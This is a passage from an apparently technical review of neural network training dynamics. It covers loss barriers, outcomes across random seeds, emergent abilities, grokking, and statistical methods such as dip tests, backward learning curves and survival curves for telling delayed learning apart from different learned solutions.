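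The conjecture is hard to test because a remaining barrier could always come from a symmetry the experimenter missed. Lubana and colleagues accounted only for reordering and thought other symmetries unlikely to matter much, but those symmetries matter a great deal in transformers.

### How noise can confine a run without a loss barrier

Although paths of low loss connect many solutions, noisy training rarely wanders along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) offers an explanation based on the loss

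L(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

Here y is the position along the floor of a valley, where the loss is zero, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise of strength T keeps x moving around zero with variance T/g(y). Averaged over this movement, the slope pushes y with a force of

−½T·g′(y)/g(y),

towards the part of the valley with gentler walls. (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of ½, which does not affect the direction.) Without noise, the force vanishes.

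In the long run, the probability of finding y at a given position is proportional to 1/√g(y), so making the walls four times as steep halves the probability. In a large network, the effect multiplies across directions. If 100 directions all become 10% steeper, the probability falls by a factor of more than 100. Rising curvature can therefore act as a barrier even when the loss along the path is flat. The paper calls this an entropic barrier.

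Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect along curved paths between independently trained image classifiers. The loss stayed low along each path, but the curvature of the loss rose towards the middle. They then started training from points along one of the paths and repeatedly moved the weights back onto it. The runs drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise causes it.

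Ordinary SGD left the path in other directions. The experiment therefore shows that noise pushes a run along the path towards its ends, but not that an unconstrained run would return to the same solution. The search method may also favour some of the many paths that exist.

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the branching experiment of Frankle and colleagues with a ResNet-20. As they moved the split later, the loss barrier between the finished copies faded before the rise in curvature between them did. They found the same pattern in a deeper network on CIFAR-100. The two effects can fade at different times because a zero loss barrier only requires the loss to stay low along the line between the copies, and the loss surface on either side of that line can still steepen. Copies that split fairly late can settle in separate, flatter parts of the same low-loss region.

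If we define a solution as one of these flatter parts, a run may commit later than the loss barrier suggests. Di Carlo and colleagues calculated the ratio of the highest to the lowest value on the line for both loss and curvature. Comparing the ratios shows which variation lasts longer, but not how strongly each one confines a run, so it is uncertain how much later the run commits.

### Separate groups of fine-tuned language models

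Networks separated by a barrier sometimes generalise differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much as in a branching experiment, all the copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a new final layer.

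Juneja and colleagues measured what they call the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. It can reveal humps that a comparison with the two ends would miss, such as the one between the aligned Pythia models. The models in Juneja and colleagues' study fell into groups of 88 and 12 by this measure.

They then compared the groups on HANS, a test with sentence pairs such as "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does.

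| Average accuracy | Group of 88 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS pairs with the same words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The two groups would have been hard to identify from MNLI scores alone. Even the larger group scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on these HANS pairs, so the shared words usually led its models to the wrong answer. The groups differ in how strongly they rely on a shortcut, and the division between them is not completely sharp. Scores within the larger group varied widely, and models near the boundary behaved a little more like the other group.

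If we count each group as a solution, the pretrained checkpoint had not committed to either, since 12% of copies ended up in one group and 88% in the other. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues also compared the models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models well inside a group moved closer to its centre, while some near the edge of the weaker group drifted towards the stronger one. Early connectivity therefore gave some indication of which group a model would end up in.

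The link between barriers and behaviour was weaker elsewhere. On the duplicate-question task, the groups scored similarly on specially reworded questions (0.436 and 0.424), and ordinary test scores separated the groups more clearly. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models stood apart, and it generalised better than the rest. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed barriers of similar size on MNLI but no clear groups. The grouping in BERT also largely disappeared when the researchers trained the new final layer first and then the whole network.

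Reordering neurons within attention heads did not connect the BERT groups, although curved paths did. The wider range of symmetries used in later studies might have lowered the barriers, but Juneja and colleagues did not test it. Even so, aligning the networks this way could not remove their difference on HANS, because a symmetry does not change a network's answers.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal activity of the same 100 BERT models and found that the two groups differed mainly in the later layers. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) tested individual attention heads by disabling them. Disabling one reduced performance on sentences with swapped subject and object by more than 40%, and disabling three made accuracy collapse. The results suggest that models which generalise better build on the same shortcut-detecting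 heads instead of replacing them with a separate algorithm. The findings extend to RoBERTa and GPT-2, but the paper leaves open whether much larger models generalise in the same way.

### What to measure besides the barrier

A study that uses barriers to identify solutions should also test the networks on new data where the possible strategies give different answers. It should compare the networks' individual answers as well as their average accuracy.

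Comparing internal activity can show where networks differ, but it cannot replace the behavioural test. Kwok and colleagues found measurable differences in activity even between copies with no barrier. Networks with similar activity can still be in different basins, because common measures of similarity ignore the order of the neurons. Disabling parts of a network, as in *The Heuristic Core*, gives more direct evidence of what its behaviour depends on.

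The study should report the barrier before and after alignment, measured on data that the alignment method did not use. It should also test the method by rearranging a copy of a network without changing its function and checking whether the method recovers the original arrangement. If the method fails this test, any barrier that remains after alignment is uninformative. Even if it passes, it may still fail to align two independently trained networks.

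Two networks that give different answers on new data have reached different solutions in the behavioural sense, whether or not a barrier separates them. If two networks agree on every test but a barrier remains after alignment, the experimenter may have missed a symmetry or the inputs on which they differ.

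## Outcomes across many random seeds

If we train many networks with different seeds and keep everything else the same, the finished networks show which outcomes occur and how often. The groups of 88 and 12 BERT models came from a population of this kind. The counts still do not show when each run committed. If a share q of all runs ends in solution A, and p(k) is again a run's probability of ending there from its state at step k, then at every step

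q(1 − q) = Var[p(k)] + E[p(k)(1 − p(k))],

where the variance and the average are taken over runs. Var[p(k)] is the part of the variation in outcomes that is already settled at step k, and the other term is the part that is still open. Final outcomes reveal only the left side.

### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than those in training. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and writes out every number from one to the other. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers used 250 random seeds at each network size for counting and 200 for addition.

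At many network sizes, accuracy on the longer problems was bimodal, with one cluster of low scores and one of high scores. The smallest addition networks all failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. In the counting task, single-layer networks of every width failed on longer sequences, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

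In the addition task, the share of successful runs rose gradually above the minimum network size, and success became the most common result only in larger networks. In the counting task, that share did not always rise with size. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell before rising again, but average accuracy among runs that scored at least 50% rose throughout, so the fall came from fewer runs succeeding.

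### How a gradual change produces a jump

Researchers usually train one network at each size and plot the scores as a scaling curve. Suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Network size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
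| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at each size, but no single run scores near it. With one run per size, the size at which the curve jumps from 5% to 90% depends partly on chance. The curve jumps exactly once in 54% of cases, falls back at least once in another 39%, and stays flat in the rest.

Zhao and colleagues found that the most common accuracy among their addition networks jumped at a certain network size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs with accuracy above 20% mostly changed gradually. In the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumped, while that for seed 205 rose almost steadily. Neither seed is special, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

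A scaling curve plots the final results of networks of different sizes, while a cliff happens within one training run, so a jump in the curve is not a cliff. The curve is flat if every run has a cliff but all sizes reach the same final loss. It can also jump when no run has a cliff, if each run improves gradually towards one of two final scores.

### Partly reinitialised language models

Training large language models from hundreds of seeds would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a public model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

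| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All runs around 25% or more |

Random guessing would score 25%, so a score near zero means that the model failed to answer in the required format. The two clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model learned the format rather than how much it knew about the exam subjects. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format reliably at 10%, but its runs split into two clusters when the data contained fewer questions.

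These 80 runs share their pretraining and most of their starting weights, so they are closer to a branching experiment than to a population of independent runs. They show that the outcome was still undetermined after the researchers had replaced the upper layers, but not how often separately pretrained models would have learned the format.

### Testing for two clusters

Zhao and colleagues checked the clusters with Hartigan's dip test. Let F(x) be the share of runs that score x or less. The test looks for the single-peaked distribution G that comes closest to F, and the remaining distance is the dip:

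dip = min over G of [ max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| ].

It then compares this value with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. The p-value is the share of those samples with a dip at least as large.

For two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of runs, so it is 0.25 for an even split and 0.05 when the smaller cluster holds 10% of runs. With 80 runs, the dip of a sample from a flat distribution exceeds about 0.05 one time in twenty, so the test can easily miss a solution that fewer than a tenth of runs reach. A large p-value is therefore not evidence that only one outcome exists. A small p-value shows that a single peak fits badly, but not that there are exactly two solutions.

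For the models trained on 10% MMLU questions, Zhao and colleagues applied the test to MMLU loss, which is continuous, and obtained p < 0.001. The loss on the training mixture formed one smooth cluster, so anyone measuring only that loss would have missed the split.

Small populations of runs give much weaker evidence. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten runs in its hardest setting, of which four scored around 0.09 and six around 0.80. It says the dip test rejects a single cluster, but the p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two bell curves also fitted the scores better than one, but this can happen when a single cluster is skewed. Even if the two clusters are real, four runs out of ten are compatible with a true share of low-scoring runs anywhere from 12% to 74%.

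*Below the Noise Floor* (2026), which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one, draws a more careful conclusion. It uses three to six seeds per setting and reports that some runs collapse, but makes no claim about how often. If two of six runs collapse, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 4% to 78%. Even with ten runs, there is a 35% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in ten. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that outcome at least once.

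### Jumps and clusters that the score creates

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden abilities reported in larger language models were a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Exact-match accuracy, for example, counts an answer as correct only if every word-piece is right. If a model gets each of 40 word-pieces right with probability r, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability r⁴⁰, which is 1.5% at r = 0.90, 13% at 0.95 and 67% at 0.99. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with model size but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold.

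Some jumps remain even when performance is measured with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, measuring the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with jumps under continuous scores, including modular arithmetic.

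The survey also criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues counted sudden abilities. Their measure divides the total improvement by the typical step between model sizes. For scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, this gives 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as sudden even though the last step is 70 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Zhao and colleagues give a different explanation, that a gradual change in the chance of success can produce a jump even when the score is continuous.

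The choice of score can also create clusters across seeds. Suppose underlying skill z follows a standard normal distribution across runs, and accuracy is Φ(3z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy then has two clusters even though z has only one, with a third of the runs scoring below 10%, a third above 90%, and the rest spread thinly in between.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule this out with a continuous error measure for the counting and addition tasks. They took the largest loss on any token of the answer to each test problem, then averaged these values over all problems. The addition networks still formed clear clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out. With two layers, where a quarter of the counting runs failed, the failures formed only a broad bump in the distribution.

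Continuity alone is not enough evidence, because Φ(3z) is continuous too. A wide gap with no runs in it is better evidence, because any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale leaves the gap empty, though it may change the gap's width. A difference in behaviour also helps, such as some Qwen models failing to produce valid answers at all.

### Training data that fit two rules

Clusters are easier to interpret when the training data fit two known rules. For example, we can combine the numbers 0 to 3 by adding them modulo 4, or by adding their binary digits without carrying. The two operations give the same answer for 12 of the 16 pairs and differ only when both numbers are odd. A network that has learned those 12 pairs perfectly could output either 2 or 0 for 1 and 1.

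Larger versions of this task use mathematical groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One such group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Another group, A₅ × Z₂, also has 120 elements, and with suitable labels the two agree on 55% of pairs. The 24-element groups S₄ and A₄ × Z₂ form a similar pair. Networks that trained only on the pairs where both groups agree ended as follows:

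| Groups | Networks | Learned the S group | Learned the A group | Learned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ and A₅ × Z₂ | 100 | about 4% | about 6% | about 90% |
| S₄ and A₄ × Z₂ | 10,000 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 93% |

The difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance, but in the larger experiment S₄ was clearly more common. The networks that learned neither group computed many different functions, and some were still changing late in training. For another pair of groups, every network that generalised learned the same group, so ambiguous data do not guarantee that different seeds will reach different solutions. Training used all the examples at every step, so there was no SGD noise and the starting weights determined each outcome.

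### Unstable grammar rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a similar ambiguity in language by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which requires the hierarchical rule of moving the main auxiliary verb. A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules.

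The networks also practised copying statements, and these statements influenced which rule they learned. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the statements never had a clause in the middle, like the one in the unicorn sentence, but most did when every statement had one. Every network scored 100% on new questions that fitted both rules, so ordinary test accuracy could not show which rule a network had learned.

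When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, some runs settled on a rule, while in others accuracy on the unambiguous test questions kept swinging up and down. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Stable runs ended at 0% or 100% accuracy, regardless of the mixture. Unstable runs often ended in between, and the two clusters were clear only when the researchers excluded these runs.

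Leaving out unstable runs could exaggerate the split, because a run that stays at 0% or 100% is stable by definition. But runs can also be stable at intermediate scores. Networks trained on fewer than five sentence structures were stable, and they applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the rule that their data favoured.

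Qin and colleagues describe a run as committed to a rule if its final accuracy is above 95% or below 5%. Because this criterion uses only the finished network's behavior, it does not show when copies of the run would have begun to reach the same rule.

For an unstable run, the result depends on when training stops. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that language models also switch back and forth between ways of generalising during pretraining. The switching remained when the paper measured the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers instead of accuracy. Performance on ten common datasets, however, stayed stable.

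Zhao and colleagues repeated the grammar task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but the seed still influenced which rule they followed.

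The type of network also affects how much outcomes vary across seeds. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* uses a classification task that fits both a counting rule and a hierarchical one. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings.

### Grouping runs by their route

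A population can also show whether runs take different routes to the same result. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, recorded 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states. At each checkpoint the run stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If s(t) is the state at checkpoint t and z(t) the list of statistics, the model assumes

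z(t) ~ N(μⱼ, Σⱼ) when s(t) = j,

so each state j has its own typical statistics μⱼ and its own pattern of variation Σⱼ. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state. Hu and colleagues drew the moves between states as a map, on which a fork means that different runs took different routes.

They trained 40 seeds of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, a task on which networks show grokking. Hu and colleagues listed three ways in which runs left the starting state:

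| Next state | Runs | Average epoch at which the network generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,810 |
| 2 | 34 | 2,950 |
| 5 | 4 | 5,450 |

All three routes ended in state 3, where the networks had low loss. The forks on this map therefore reflect differences in timing and are not evidence that the runs reached different solutions. The forks disappeared and the networks learned about 30 times faster when the researchers used smaller batches and added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network.

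Conversely, an 18-layer ResNet followed one route in all 40 runs on CIFAR-100, but the runs forked into different routes after Hu and colleagues removed the network's batch normalisation and shortcut connections. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task.

The time runs spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long the addition networks took to generalise, but only 9% for the normal ResNet. Hu and colleagues point out that the calculation uses the whole run, so it is not a forecast. The model also divides training into separate states even if the weights change continuously, so a fork on the map does not prove that a bifurcation occurred.

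### Fifty pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a population of pretrained language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determines both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 saved checkpoints.

Most runs of the same size improved similarly and reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers differed more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards.

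Only two runs stood out, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Both had spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy, which looks more like unstable training than a second solution. Two cases out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

Using the same kind of hidden Markov model as Hu and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues found that the two runs departed from the usual route long before their accuracy fell. The time spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten largest models. That figure rests on only ten runs and depends heavily on the two unusual ones. With so few runs, four independent random predictors would account for 44% of the variation on average. The time spent in each state did not predict final accuracy when the researchers used only the early part of each run, and it became a reliable predictor only after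 about 120,000 steps.

Individual skills were much less uniform across the same fifty runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each model could complete a repeated string of numbers. All ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, but at smaller sizes some had not learned the skill by the end of training. Models of the same size learned it at very different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

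The probability of the correct next word-piece stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump is not an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. To look for a cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the model had lacked those patterns before the jump.

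Each test used a single example. Performance on different examples of the same skill could jump at different steps, so an average over many examples can rise smoothly. The population results also don't establish whether the small models without the skill had settled on a different solution or were only learning more slowly.

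## Overlaying test-loss curves to tell delay from choice

We can plot the test-loss curves of many runs on the same axes and shift them so that their drops line up. This often shows whether runs whose loss has not yet dropped are late or have settled on a different solution.

### Drawing and aligning the curves

The procedure has four steps:

1. Plot the test loss of every run as a separate curve, with the same linear time axis for all.
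2. Mark the step at which each run drops. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, takes the moment when the test error passes the midpoint between its plateau and its final level.
3. Shift each curve so that its marked step becomes time zero. Count the runs that never drop separately, since they have nothing to align.
4. Compare the shapes of the shifted curves, the spread of the marked steps and the levels at which the curves settle.

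If the shifted curves coincide and every run reaches the same test loss, the runs probably differ only in timing. If the runs settle at clearly different test losses, more than one outcome was probably possible.

The same plot works for copies of one checkpoint. If the copies' curves coincide without a shift, the checkpoint had already determined both the timing of the drop and the final loss. If they coincide only after a shift, the timing was not yet determined. If they settle at different levels, the final loss was not yet determined.

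Machine learning has no settled name for this plot, but psychologists call it a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners whose accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%, each at a different time. Their average accuracy rose gradually, although no individual learner improved gradually. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners at their jumps, the average jumped too. In experiments where people learned a rule for sorting patterns, aligned accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, recommend the same alignment for studies of animal learning.

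### One hundred runs

Suppose 100 runs start on a plateau with a test loss of 2.0. Each run drops to 0.1 within 200 steps, and the drops begin at evenly spaced times between steps 4,000 and 8,000. The average loss therefore falls about 20 times more slowly than the loss of any run in mid-drop. At step 6,000, 45 runs have finished dropping, 5 are on the way down and 50 are still at 2.0. The losses form two clusters because the runs drop at different times, though the same pattern could appear if half the runs had converged to a worse solution. By step 8,200 every run has reached 0.1, and if the curves are shifted in time so that their drops line up, all 100 are identical.

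Now suppose that half the runs never drop, while the other half begin to drop at evenly spaced times between steps 4,000 and 6,000. One run begins every 40 steps, just as before, so the two populations are identical until step 6,000:

| Step | Average loss if all runs drop | Average loss if half never drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 6,000 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 7,000 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| 9,000 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

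These two populations have indistinguishable curves up to step 6,000, so the experimenter has to keep training to tell them apart. Alignment alone would not help, because the runs that do drop look the same in both populations and alignment leaves out the runs that differ. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across seeds resemble the population in which half the runs never drop, but some of their low-scoring runs might also have improved with more training.

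Theory predicts nearly pure delay in some small networks. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the time a run takes to leave a symmetric saddle grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, d. With random Gaussian starting weights of fixed scale, this time includes a ½ log d term, so going from 100 to 10,000 inputs lengthens the plateau by about 2.3 units of time. In simulations, the descent after the escape took nearly the same time regardless of the number of inputs. Smaller starting weights also lengthen the plateau, as in linear networks. In smooth nonlinear networks, *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that this delay grows either logarithmically or as a power law, depending on how many layers start small.

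### Equal loss, different solutions

Runs that settle at the same test loss can still have learned different rules, like the BERT models that scored alike on MNLI but not on HANS. Their overlaid curves would look as if the runs differed only in timing. A second overlay can check this by plotting the loss on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers, with the curves shifted by the times marked on the first overlay. If these curves separate, the runs have learned different rules, though they may have committed to them before the difference became visible.

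Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, separated delay from choice in small networks that generalise late. In their main task, the network judges whether two numbers have the same parity. At hundreds of points along the plateau, they saved the full training state and made ten copies. They raised or lowered each copy's weight decay by a different amount for 500 epochs, then restored it and let training continue. They recorded when each copy's test accuracy first reached a threshold such as 95%. They also measured the loss barrier between each copy and the undisturbed run, taking both networks at the point where they first reached 95%.

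The method works because it compares the networks at equal accuracy rather than at equal times. At a given step, a late copy may still be on the plateau when the undisturbed run's loss has finished dropping, and the two would look like different solutions.

Early in the plateau, a change in weight decay could move the drop earlier or later, and the copies could end up separated from the undisturbed run by a barrier. In one example run, this changed around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, some 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%. From then on, extra weight decay made the network generalise sooner and reduced weight decay made it generalise later, with larger changes having larger effects, and the barriers fell towards zero. Late changes therefore mainly altered the delay, while early ones could also alter the basin. Because Lin and Wang compared networks of equal accuracy, a shifted plot of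 the accuracy curves could easily have failed to show the separate basins.

Late copies could also have lower barriers because they have less time left to drift apart. Lin and Wang argue against this explanation by comparing changes made only 500 epochs apart and following the copies for several thousand epochs. Copies from the earlier change left the original path, while copies from the later one largely stayed on it. The link between orderly timing and low barriers varied by task. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the timing became orderly. The networks trained on all examples at every step, so the experiment measures sensitivity to weight decay, not to SGD noise.

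### How the plot can mislead

**Logarithmic time axes** make late drops look steeper. On such an axis, a drop lasting from step 400 to step 600 takes up 18% of the width of a tenfold increase, whereas one lasting from step 100,000 to step 105,000 takes up only 2%, although it lasts 25 times as long. Sliding a curve along a logarithmic axis also stretches or compresses it in time, so two curves can line up even if one drop took far longer than the other.

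Smoothing has the opposite effect, since a moving average over 1,000 steps turns a 200-step drop into a 1,200-step decline. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe the same problem in animal experiments, where averaging over a whole training session hides rapid improvement within it.

Sparse checkpoints make it hard to measure the shape and timing of a drop in loss. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a drop lasting 50 steps and one lasting 900 can each appear as a single jump. Baherwani and colleagues had Pythia checkpoints at this spacing for most of training, so they dated each new skill to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first with it. They found that pair by binary search, which works only if a model doesn't lose the skill again, and they checked that this held. Lin and Wang avoided the problem by testing their networks every 25 epochs until accuracy reached 60%,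 and then every epoch.

Learning-rate schedules can change the shape of a drop. If the learning rate halves at step 6,000, a run whose loss starts to drop after that may take 400 steps to finish dropping instead of 200, even though its weights follow the same path. Plotting loss against the sum of the learning rates so far corrects for this as long as the steps are small. A schedule can also make the loss drop at the same step in every run, as when a cut in the learning rate ends an oscillation.

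Noisy measurements can make the average loss appear to drop when the true loss is constant. Suppose the true loss is always 1.0, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we align the runs so that time zero is each run's first measurement below 0.8. The average is then 1.01 before time zero, 0.76 at time zero and 1.00 afterwards. Using half the test examples to locate the drop and the other half to draw the curves removes this artefact. Smith and Ell instead simulated learners of known ability, and found that the artefact could not account for the large jump in people's accuracy.

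Averaging over test examples can hide drops within a single run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looks for these drops by grouping examples whose losses change together. Averaging over seeds can also make training look unstable when no single run is. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) plots each seed separately because, under one of its training methods, each run is stable but different runs follow very different paths.

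Selection can make runs look more alike than they are. Of the 1,000 runs that Lin and Wang trained on their main task, 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy, and 105 of those also had a long plateau and a sharp rise. They analysed the first 30 of these 105. An overlay of the 30 curves shows what typical grokking looks like in this task, but the curves look similar partly because they were selected for their shape. The overlay can't show whether the 823 runs that ended below 95% were late or had reached another solution.

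### Runs that stop before they drop

A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet dropped at each step. It can include runs that stopped early, because such a run still shows that its drop had not come by the time it stopped. The usual estimate, due to Kaplan and Meier, is

S(t) = product over all drop times tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number of runs that drop at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still training and not yet dropped just before then.

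Suppose that one of ten runs drops at step 4,000 and another at step 5,000, which brings the curve down to 0.8. At step 5,500, a computer failure stops three more, leaving five. When one of these drops at step 6,000, the curve falls to 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Leaving out the three stopped runs would have given 0.57, and assuming that they never drop would have given 0.70. The estimate is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to when a run would have dropped, so it fails if the experimenter stops the runs that look hopeless.

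For the 100 invented runs, the survival curve falls to zero if all of them drop and levels off at 0.5 if half never do. But a level stretch has to be long to be good evidence that the remaining runs will never drop. If the chance of dropping is the same at every step, 50 runs that all go 2,000 steps without dropping are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average further wait of about 33,000 steps.

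This matters for claims that some settings never lead to grokking. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings, each for up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 59 had not generalised by the end. Kataria concludes that weak weight decay suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. The experiment supports the weaker claim that generalisation often takes more than 150,000 steps under those settings. Yang's transformer, a different network, took 147,000 steps to generalise with a weight decay of 0.1.

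Average drop times need similar care. If we stop the 100 runs at step 6,000, those that have begun to drop did so at step 5,000 on average. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also reports a restricted mean, which counts every run that hasn't begun to drop as if it did so at the time limit, giving 5,500 here. The true average is 6,000 if every run eventually drops, and it doesn't exist if half never do. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) points out that when no run drops before the time limit, the restricted mean equals that limit.

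### Random escape or steady drift

The spread of waiting times gives some evidence of what happens on the plateau. If every run has the same small chance q of escaping at each step, the share of runs still waiting after t steps is (1 − q)ᵗ. The wait is memoryless, since a run that has waited a long time is no closer to escaping than one that has just begun. The standard deviation of the waiting times is then about equal to their mean.

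Alternatively, a run may make steady but invisible progress at speed v towards a threshold at distance a. With noise of strength σ, the mean wait is a/v, and the standard deviation is σ/√(av) times the mean. When the drift is strong compared with the noise, nearly all runs take about the same time. With a mean wait of 6,000 steps, the two models predict:

| Share of runs that have dropped | Memoryless escape | Drift, standard deviation 10% of mean |
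|---|---|---|
| By step 600 | 10% | almost none |
| By step 3,000 | 39% | almost none |
| By step 6,000 | 63% | 52% |
| By step 12,000 | 86% | almost all |

Neither model implies a choice between solutions. A run can wait at random for an escape that always leads to the same place.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) measured how long networks took to solve a hard problem, to test whether they solved it by luck. Each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The correct output is the product of a few of them, and the network has to discover which ones. If three of 30 values matter, there are 4,060 possible combinations. A random guesser would be as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs would succeed unusually early. In a million training runs, none did, although some took far longer than the rest. Widening the network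 also stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a random search should keep getting faster as more searchers work in parallel.

When Barak and colleagues trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different batches, the loss curves nearly coincided, so the starting weights set most of the delay. A simple model accounts for both this and the long tail of slow runs. Suppose a quantity grows as x₀eᵗ and the loss drops when its size reaches 1, so the delay is log(1/|x₀|). If x₀ varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001, the loss drops by t = 7.3 in half the runs and before t = 5 in fewer than one in ten billion. It still hasn't dropped in 1% of runs at t = 11.3 and in 0.1% at t = 13.6. The late part of this survival curve is exponential, as in a memoryless escape, although the starting value determines each run's delay exactly. An exponential tail is therefore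 weak evidence of random escape unless the loss also drops at different times in runs with the same starting weights.

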